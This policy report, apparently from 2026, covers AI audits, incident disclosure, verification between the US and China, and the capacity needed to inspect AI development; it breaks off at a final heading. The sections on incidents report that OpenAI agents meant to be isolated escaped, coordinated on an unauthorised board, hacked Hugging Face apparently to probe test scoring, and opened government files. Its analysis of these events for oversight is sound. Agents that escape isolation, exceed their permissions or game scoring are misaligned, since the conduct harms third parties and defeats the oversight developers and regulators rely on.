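There is unusually strong evidence from Gujarat, India, that an auditor's honesty depends on who hires them. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as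 within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and a smokestack is far easier to measure than a language model.

Liability can help, but checking auditors' work more often is better than relying on large penalties. Suppose an AI auditor expects $10 million in fees from a client over five years and would lose it all by writing a harsh report. If a regulator re-examines 5 per cent of audits and detects a false one 80 per cent of the time, the auditor has a 4 per cent chance of exposure. If the auditor considers only money, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter it, and a penalty that large would bankrupt most testing firms. If the regulator re-examined half of all audits, $25 million would be enough. Re-examining half is feasible because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

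### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian government files. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later.

That is much longer than any of the deadlines regulators have set. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they are complying with the AI Act, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI was slow to disclose the access if it learned of it in June. If it learned only in September, its monitoring had failed for most of the summer to detect that an agent was in a government's files. The two failures need different remedies, and an outsider could tell which one occurred only from OpenAI's internal records.

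The state laws might not have applied even if the incident had been discovered promptly. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so reading somebody else's files may well fall outside it. A report under any of these rules goes to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, who might not pass it on to Canberra. A better rule would require the developer to directly tell the owner of the affected system, who can check its access logs, change its passwords and work out what the agent saw.

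By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine them, and Australia had no such power. Two examples can't prove that this made the difference, but we would expect this pattern if companies prioritize regulators who can punish them.

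### Outside investigators at OpenAI

Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Those agents were supposed to be in a controlled test, yet OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

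OpenAI then let in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and all three organisations published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) drew on records of the agents' actions and messages. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A regulator could not have learned this by requesting policy documents. An auditor of the kind the Accord describes could have asked beforehand whether the agents were isolated, and tested this by trying to pass a message between two of them.

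METR was less certain about why the agents did it. They seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This is an inference, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what matters. In any investigation of this kind, outsiders also can't easily establish that the company's records are complete. And a thorough account of one incident doesn't reveal others. The Australian government, for example, learned about its files 15 days after these reports came out.

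### Compulsory or voluntary

The best argument for compulsory checks is that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when the checks matter most. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although AISI could not verify the final safeguards, and AISI had no power to make it wait. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice. A careful company also spends money and weeks on audits while a careless rival moves ahead, so even firms that want checks have reason to prefer a law that binds everyone. Those at risk, such as Hugging Face and its users, also never agreed to rely on a developer's promises.

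Supporters of voluntary checks can cite AISI, which has no legal powers yet has published far more about what frontier models can do than any regulator that has them. Companies switched off safeguards for its testers, and OpenAI opened its records to METR within weeks. A company facing a possible fine of 3 per cent of turnover might instead respond through its lawyers and disclose only what the law requires. The National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could quickly go out of date. Regulators with compulsory powers also still need skilled staff, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resources of the EU's enforcement.

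The second argument supports letting evaluators choose their methods, but it gives little reason to leave testing voluntary. METR got its access after an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, when OpenAI badly needed an outsider to vouch for its account. Nothing obliges the next company to grant similar access after an incident that only it knows about. A law could require access and incident reports while leaving evaluators free to change their methods as models change. The EU could try this without waiting for its 2027 recruits, because Article 92 already allows it to appoint outside experts. It could send a team like METR's into a developer before an incident, with a legal right to see the records.

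## Negotiating inspection between rival states

The EU can send testers into a company that sells its models in Europe, but nobody can send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre without that government's consent. Most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries, whose governments have so far agreed to little beyond holding talks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

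*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents during Xi's visit to Washington that week, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

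The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said the next day that they would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

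Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Very little of this can be verified. The two governments can send test messages to check that the incident channel works, but neither can check that the other reports what it should, because they haven't said publicly what counts as a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they haven't said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The joint guardrails have no published content to verify.

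TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough under the Shenzhen understanding. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but takes a weaker form. Neither promise gives outsiders a way to see who or what made a decision.

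The talks also came at an awkward time. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and China's government objected.

### Four agreements, from the least access to the most

Possible agreements differ greatly in how much they let a rival see.

| Agreement | Main evidence | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
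| Notice of serious incidents | Reports, compared with what the other side learns for itself | Weak points in models and defences |
| Exchange of test methods | Both sides run the same test on the same public model | Dangerous test questions, ways of drawing out a model's skills |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Declarations, chip lists, usage records | Total compute, bottlenecks, release schedules |
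| Limits on training | All the evidence for advance notice, plus inspections and a search for hidden sites | Military and intelligence work, training methods, model weights |

**Incident notice** does not require inspectors. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and a joint review after each incident. The group would be modelled on the talks the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea. Those forces also have a telephone link, but it is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

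Each side can estimate how honestly the other reports incidents. Suppose American investigators discover ten serious Chinese incidents on their own, and China had already reported four of them. The best estimate of China's reporting rate is 40 per cent, though so few cases are consistent with anything from about 12 to 74 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because the incidents foreigners notice are the hardest to hide.

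**Exchanging test methods** carries risk because a good test of whether a model can help to make a pathogen contains hints about how to make one. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities or expose sensitive information, and find verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable subjects. The two sides could exchange scoring rules and harmless practice questions, and keep the dangerous questions to themselves. If both got the same score for a model that anyone can download, they would know that they were running the same test, but not whether the other side used it on its own unreleased models.

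A government can also improve its own testing without waiting for its rival. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". The approach reveals very few secrets but gives neither side much evidence about the other.

**Advance notice of training runs** resembles a 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. China has no such treaty with the United States, but it gave Washington some notice before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Satellites can detect a launch, so a state that fails to give notice is soon caught. A training run produces no such visible signal, so the parties need chip lists and usage records to back up the declarations. They also need to watch for false notices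 as well as missing ones, because a state might declare runs it never carries out to mislead its rival about how fast it is progressing.

**Limits on training** require the most access for inspectors, because a state that stops at a limit loses more if its rival cheats. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances while allowing today's safe uses of AI. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses inside some of each country's most secret buildings, and search for undeclared buildings.

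### What the Oxford report found

*Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements states could verify if the conditions were bad. It makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a training run over many small data centres and lose almost no efficiency, so inspectors can't limit themselves to large sites.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute may produce a much more capable model.
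- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover that secret work in detail.

Its ratings compare the present with the position after five years of serious effort:

| Example agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
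| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing knowledge has "political limits" because the sender must be willing to risk its misuse. The United States and China could start now on a channel for reporting incidents and an exchange of test methods, since both are ways of sharing knowledge. Advance notice and limits on training both depend on regulating work in data centres, which states can't yet verify.

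To make data-centre inspections acceptable to both sides, states would install narrow-purpose checking equipment in their data centres and build a "mutually verified data centre". Both sides would inspect its building, chips and code. Each could then submit encrypted records to it, and it would reveal only agreed information, such as whether any training run had passed the threshold. The trusted cluster that checks recorded network traffic does the same job on a smaller scale.

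The rating for pooled resources may be the most useful, because states already know how to run shared institutions. The report's historical example is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled industries that had supplied their armies in two world wars. A jointly funded laboratory for verification equipment would also be a pooled resource, and might help states reach harder agreements later.

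The forecast for data centres is encouraging, but it depends on five years of serious effort, which no government has announced, and nobody has tried such a system between rivals. The weapons row suggests that the Shenzhen understanding, the year's only commitment on how either side may use AI, would be hard to verify. The understanding concerns computers at headquarters rather than the mobile weapons that the report finds hardest to regulate, but the evidence about who gave an order is at least as secret.

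### Why more assurance can expose more secrets

Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks that these problems make one another worse. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. It is meant only to prevent surprise and doesn't cap anyone's progress.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have studied why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it in a later war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have shown that this problem is much worse for some technologies than for others. A missile silo is large, doesn't move and has no civilian use, so satellites can count silos without learning much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who finds out which will also see a company's commercial processes. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo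 but, like a fermenter, can be used for both civilian and military work.

Suppose a data centre reports only its total chip use each week. If the figure stays near 95 per cent for twelve weeks and then falls to 40, a rival can guess that a training run has ended and that a new model is coming. Satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records would improve the guess. The rival can also keep the figures and reanalyse them years later with better AI. As analysis improves, a state therefore has to hide more, which leaves more doubt. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use that doubt to demand further access.

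The site could instead report one figure every three months, which would blur the twelve-week pattern. But the 58-day run on diverted chips in the earlier example could then start and finish between reports.

Jointly built equipment could ease this trade-off. A mutually verified data centre could examine encrypted records every hour and report to the rival only that it had found no undeclared run. Checks could then be frequent without frequent disclosures, which would leave little new data for better analysis to draw on. Daley calls the property he wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state.

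Nuclear experts have worked on the same problem for decades. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a detector that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light, depending on whether it finds weapons-grade plutonium. Neither side has to see the measurements, but each has to believe that the other hasn't tampered with the detector, and that proved very hard to establish. An AI version would be even harder to trust because its code would need regular updates as training methods changed.

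Even with perfect equipment, a state that wants to look inside a rival's facilities has a reason to raise alarms, because an alarm leads to a visit and the visit exposes secrets. The equipment also can't find undeclared data centres. States will keep using satellites, informers and purchasing records to look for those, and Daley's argument applies fully to that search.

A neutral inspector could examine the raw records without showing them to either rival, but it would also have to protect them from hackers. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the wireless network of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague from a car parked next door. Inspectors may also have divided loyalties. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government there. A neutral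 body is therefore best used to run and guard the joint equipment without reading the data that goes into it.

These measures help only if both sides want a deal. Daley notes that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would gain little from giving warning of its progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this might still accept an incident channel, but it has less reason to agree to give notice of training runs.

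### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The agency's practice of comparing states' declarations with inspection results and outside information applies to AI without change.

The easiest tool to copy is the agency's database of public information. Software searches the web twice a day for articles, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear technology, and labels each by country and facility. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. A version for AI would collect news of chip shipments, patents, research and model releases. Krawec rates it as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without asking any government or company.

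She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States can send the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as trade data, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish documents about their new models, and could also report incidents, outside audits and the results of attempts to make a model misbehave. But companies may stop publishing when the news is bad. Compulsory lists of a site's hardware get the lowest of the three ratings.

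For inspectors' own equipment, the test is whether the evidence depends on a physical object or on what a computer did.

The IAEA closes containers with *seals* that show whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors could also seal a store of unused chips or the case around a network tap. But an operator can send new work to a sealed rack through its cables, so an intact seal shows only that nobody has touched the hardware.

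*Cameras* have the same limit, because a rack looks the same whatever it is computing. They could show that nobody had carried chips out between visits, but they would need to be aimed carefully to avoid recording screens, staff and cooling designs.

Random inspection carries over well from nuclear fuel rods to chips on a list, because the sampling arithmetic is the same. The IAEA's accounting for nuclear material also has an equivalent, which is accounting for a site's chip-hours.

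*Environmental sampling* doesn't carry over from nuclear to AI inspection. In 2003, IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which Iran had thoroughly renovated, and still found particles of enriched uranium, which proved that undeclared work had taken place. An operator who deletes the files from a forbidden training run leaves nothing comparable behind. This is probably the biggest loss in the move to AI, since sampling is one of the few tools that can expose past cheating at a site the state has cleaned.

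Inspectors also can't keep accounts of finished AI models as they can of plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original in place, while stealing plutonium leaves the owner with less of it. They can still keep accounts of chips and chip-hours.

### When China and the United States have let each other look

Shih and colleagues explore what the two countries might verify together, based on how the countries have cooperated before. Outside AI, each has sometimes accepted more scrutiny from the other than their rivalry would suggest.

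The case most like an inspection concerns company audits. For years China refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the auditors' papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually have removed those companies from American stock exchanges had China kept refusing. China agreed to inspections in August 2022. More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two accounting firms, and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. They could view documents containing some personal data but not copy them.

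Export checks followed a similar course that year. American officials had struggled to visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods. In October 2022, the United States began giving foreign governments 60 days to allow each check. If a government missed the deadline, the buyer went on a warning list. By December, American officials had completed enough checks to take about two dozen Chinese companies off the list.

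In both cases China admitted foreign officials when its companies would otherwise have lost access to a market they valued. Access to American chips might have been a similar incentive in AI negotiations, but China seems to value it less now. Bessent says China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own. The United States would also have to offer access to its own sites, which it didn't have to do when it negotiated over company accounts.

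From about 1980, American instruments in western China, operated by Chinese technicians, tracked Soviet missile tests, and both governments used the data. The two governments trusted each other very little, but both were concerned about the Soviet Union. Rival states might similarly share a concern about rogue AI agents or terrorists with access to a capable model, which is one reason to expect an incident channel to work better than limits on training.

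### Who would send the inspectors

A bilateral body, such as Daley's proposed joint secretariat, could start soonest because only two governments have to agree. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes until the 1980s, have run a joint agency since 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects those sites, so other states needn't rely on the two neighbours' word. But Argentina and Brazil were far less hostile to each other than Washington and Beijing are now, and had already decided against building weapons. Bilateral inspections also expose each side's secrets to the country it most wants to keep them from.

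A UN body would have wider legitimacy and could cover chips in other countries. Its findings might carry more weight with governments that trust neither power. But the United States and China could each veto Security Council action, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China is keener on international bodies, and in 2025 it proposed a new AI organisation based in Shanghai, which the United States is unlikely to join. Krawec suggests starting less ambitiously with a research initiative on verification, possibly within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the partnership, so this arrangement would suit developing common standards but not negotiating a deal between the rivals.

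Middle powers can offer neutrality, but they also control some of the hardware that advanced AI depends on. The Netherlands makes equipment needed to manufacture advanced chips, South Korea makes memory the chips need, and many other countries host data centres. Daley accepts that even a bilateral agreement would depend on these countries' cooperation. They could begin by registering their own chips and inspecting one another. They wouldn't need permission from Washington or Beijing, and they would train inspectors whom both governments might later use. The IAEA helps its members with civilian nuclear technology if they meet their safeguards obligations. A group of middle powers could reward its members with shared computing power on similar terms.

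Australia would be a strong member of such a group. When India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia also hosts about 20 of the monitoring stations that detect nuclear explosions, and in 2025 it announced an AI safety institute. But it is an American ally with a joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, so China would have little reason to accept Australian inspectors as neutral. Australia could help design equipment, train staff, and sit on a panel that included countries closer to China. Both sides would more easily accept Singapore or Switzerland as the site of a mutually verified data centre.

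A small joint agency would probably work best. It would decide when to query monitoring equipment kept on neutral ground, with guards and technicians from several other countries. The two governments could rehearse this arrangement without risk. When Britain and Norway practised inspecting a warhead, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear state and Britain played the inspector, so the exercise exposed no real design. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar exercise with a few racks of old chips. One team would hide a training run among ordinary work, the other would try to find it using only the equipment's output, and then they would swap roles.

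## Building the capacity in time

A rehearsal with old chips would take months to organise, and the newest models would keep improving in the meantime. The same problem affects every part of *verification capacity*, which is the legal access, staff, tools, money and time an institution has for verification. A government can estimate how far behind it will fall by comparing how fast AI improves with how long it takes to pass a law, hire people and test equipment.

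### How fast the models improve

METR, the research group that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known measure. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model would complete successfully half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

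Time horizons have grown exponentially, but estimates of the rate differ. Fist, Khan and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months in recommendations published in August 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, down from an earlier estimate of 109. After METR updated its tasks in November, Faisal (2026) relayed a figure of about 3.6 months and a report that the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week.

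METR's earlier tasks had become too short to measure such models. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR 2026, *February 2026 progress report*). When a model can do nearly all the tasks, a few results on the hardest ones can change the estimate greatly. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its revised set of tasks was then 99 days old. The main public measure remained unreliable for the strongest models for more than six months, until METR published results from longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

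Other hard tests have not lasted much longer. GPQA, a set of science questions that people can't easily answer with a web search, appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4 got 39 per cent right. Ten months later, OpenAI's o1 scored higher on the hardest questions than the PhD-level experts the company had recruited to answer them. In April 2026, no model had finished AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, but one did the next month.

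Some critics think the time-horizon chart exaggerates what models can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate doesn't address reliability. Low reliability should worry an employer, but it is less reassuring to a security official because an attacker can often try again. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses records of real work inside AI companies to calculate that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

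Real work is messier than METR's tasks, but the models are improving at it too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, by the company's own measurements, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic required METR to remove some evidence from the published report. The investigation also covered models that Anthropic hadn't released, so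 a government that tests only public models is already behind the company's development.

### How long institutions take

| | Start | First checks | Time taken | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Commission proposes the Act, April 2021 | Power to enforce, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Older models have until August 2027 |
| IAEA safeguards | Agency founded, July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | About 5 years | Comprehensive agreements from 1972, stronger protocol in 1997 |
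| Test-ban monitoring network | Treaty opens for signature, September 1996 | First stations certified, 2000 | About 4 years | About nine-tenths of 337 planned facilities certified by the mid-2020s |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government announces its forerunner, April 2023 | First published test results, May 2024 | 13 months | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |

Britain was fastest because it set up a testing team without first passing a law, but this meant companies could refuse to cooperate. The EU was slower because it passed a law, which gave it legal powers. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission proposed that law, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft.

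An international group of scientists started designing a test-ban monitoring network in 1976 and held its first worldwide trial in 1984, long before governments agreed on a treaty. The treaty still isn't in force, but the Stimson Center notes that the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests and provides tsunami warnings to 20 countries. The warnings give governments a reason to keep paying for the network.

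The IAEA shows how large a mature inspectorate can become. It has roughly 2,500 staff, including nearly 300 inspectors, and spends about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards. Its inspectors spend about 14,000 days a year in the field and cover more than 1,300 sites. That works out to about €10,700 per day in the field, including the supporting laboratories and analysts.

### What nine doublings mean

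Suppose a law takes three years from proposal to enforcement. If time horizons double every four months, that is nine doublings:

2⁹ = 512

If models can do 40-hour tasks when the debate starts, then after nine doublings they would be able to do 20,480-hour tasks, or about ten years of one person's work, when the law takes effect. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same period, task length would grow by a factor of about 35 if it doubled every seven months, and about 5,000 if it doubled every 89 days. The EU's 63 months also come to nine doublings at the seven-month rate.

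Even if the trend continues, the factor of 512 measures task length, not difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Verification won't become 512 times harder either, because much of it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Inspectors who need 59 random checks to find a 5 per cent violation today will still need 59 in three years. But they will have to find smaller hidden sites. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the earlier example, it will fall to a twenty-seventh in three years. A job that took 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days would then take about 1,200 chips and less than 2 megawatts, which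 satellites could easily miss. That is a serious problem, but inspectors could keep their register and sampling methods and lower the threshold.

Capability tests go out of date much faster, because testers have to invent harder tasks. Timing three experts on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours requires 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three working years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles three more times, each new task would take 320 hours, and the same exercise would require 24 working years. Testers will increasingly have to estimate how long people would take, or use real targets whose difficulty is already known, such as well-defended software.

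A test that has become too easy for the leading models may still be useful for checking others, since IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by about eight months. Legal powers also go out of date slowly, provided the law defines officials' access to models and records in general terms and doesn't name particular tests.

### Quantum computing moves in jumps

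Quantum computing has no comparable doubling time. Between 2019 and 2025, the best-known estimate of the qubits needed to break an RSA-2048 key halved about every 17 months. At that rate, it would have been about 700,000 in February 2026. The estimate published that month was under 100,000, though it was for different hardware.

Changing encryption takes a decade or more but is fairly predictable. To finish by 2035, a department with 4 million devices would have to convert more than 1,200 every day. Software updates can convert many devices at once, but the department has to find those devices first.

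A breakthrough in quantum computing doesn't add to the work of finding old encryption, but it may leave less time to do it. Governments therefore need steady funding to replace that encryption and should start before they know when a code-breaking machine will arrive. They also need a small team of physicists who can assess a sudden claim within weeks. That team should stay together even in years with little progress, because specialists who leave for start-ups will be hard to replace after the next breakthrough.

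### A building plan

The AI steps below are listed in the order a government should start them. The staff and hardware figures come from IFP. The lead times are rough estimates based mainly on the institutions above and on published estimates for fitting secure equipment to existing chips.

| Step | Lead time | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access | 1 to 5 years | Mostly officials' time | Officials can demand documents but can't test the model |
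| Staff | 1 to 2 years | $84 million a year for 184 people | Posts stay empty, or testers leave for the companies they test |
| Secure test facilities | About 1 year | Tens of millions of dollars | Developers won't bring their newest models |
| Equipment trials | 2 to 3 years | About $18 million or more for each team's hardware | Only the makers have tried to defeat the equipment |
| Joint exercises | About 2 years | Mostly staff time, if the chips are old | The side playing the cheat never wins |
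| Permanent inspection | About 5 years from the start of serious work | €40 million to €130 million a year for 100 sites | Visits slip and alarms stay unresolved |

The first five steps would take between 7 and 13 years if done one after another, but most of them can overlap. Britain hired testers without passing a law, and engineers can try out equipment while diplomats negotiate access. With enough overlap, five years is plausible. *Verification for International AI Governance* also rates rules for data centres as verifiable after five years.

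**Legal access** comes first because it can take the longest to secure, although California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. But IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. IFP wants Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, including when a company uses a model only internally.

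**Staff** are scarce. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world who work on technical AI verification, and calls that count optimistic. Its $84 million, which it describes as a minimum, would give the American testing centre more than eight times its present maximum budget. Governments could also draw on a wider pool. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes about 40 people meeting to plan verification for AI treaties, and *AViD Workshop 2026* drew more than 100 researchers and engineers from related fields. Small teams can also achieve a lot. METR had only about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A government that hired half of METR's staff would gain good testers but damage one of the few independent sources of evidence.

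**Secure test facilities** need current hardware. IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack-scale system more than $3 million. It wants a new consortium of government, industry and charities to set up shared test sites, with companies lending some of the equipment. Borrowing equipment would save money, but inspectors who train on a developer's equipment should also practise on machines the developer hasn't prepared.

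**Equipment trials** should reward people for finding weaknesses. IFP proposes a contest in which each team runs real AI work on its own small cluster, using less than 1 megawatt, and signs mock agreements with the other teams about how it will use the cluster. Teams win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team cheated. If a rack holds 72 chips and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, a cluster within that power limit could have six racks, which would cost at least $18 million. Five teams would need at least $90 million of hardware if nobody lent them any.

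IFP also recommends a research programme at DARPA, modelled on the agency's Project Vela. Vela began in 1959 to develop ways to detect nuclear explosions, and its first satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. The United States could sign the treaty with some confidence partly because engineers had started work on detection four years earlier.

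**Permanent inspection** costs more the more often inspectors visit. Sending two inspectors to each of 100 data centres for five days every three months would take 4,000 days in the field a year, or about €43 million at the IAEA's average cost. The 58-day training run in the earlier example could start and finish between two of those visits. Monthly visits would make this much harder, but would cost about €128 million a year. Equipment that reports continuously could save most of the difference, which is a good reason to fund trials of it first.

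### Practising before there is a treaty

Britain and Norway began to practise warhead verification in 2007, although no treaty gave foreign inspectors the right to watch a state dismantle a nuclear weapon. In June 2009 they held a full exercise in Norway, in which Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played foreign inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

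The inspectors followed the weapon through a mock dismantlement without seeing its design. Their hosts escorted them and covered sensitive objects, while the inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation detectors to make sure nobody swapped the containers. With these tools, the inspectors could confirm that the container at the end was the same as the one at the beginning, but not that it had ever held a real weapon. The two countries developed their red-and-green-light detector to help inspectors check whether it had.

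A second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, dealt with how to admit inspectors to a sensitive site. In 2017 the United States and Sweden joined the original partners for a larger exercise at a British air force base. The work produced no treaty and didn't involve a hostile power. But it took only two willing governments to start, and it gave engineers, security officers and diplomats experience they could not have gained from a paper design.

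AI exercises could measure inspectors' detection rate, which the warhead exercises couldn't easily do. Suppose one team hides a forbidden training run in some rounds and does only permitted work in others, and inspectors don't know which is which. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they can detect at least 90 per cent of hidden runs, inspectors would have to catch 29 out of 29. If the exercise also included 29 innocent rounds to count false alarms, and each round lasted a week, it would take just over a year. Running rounds on several clusters at once would shorten it. The result would apply only to the tricks the hiding team had thought of, so each new exercise should include new people on that team.

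### Slow down or catch up

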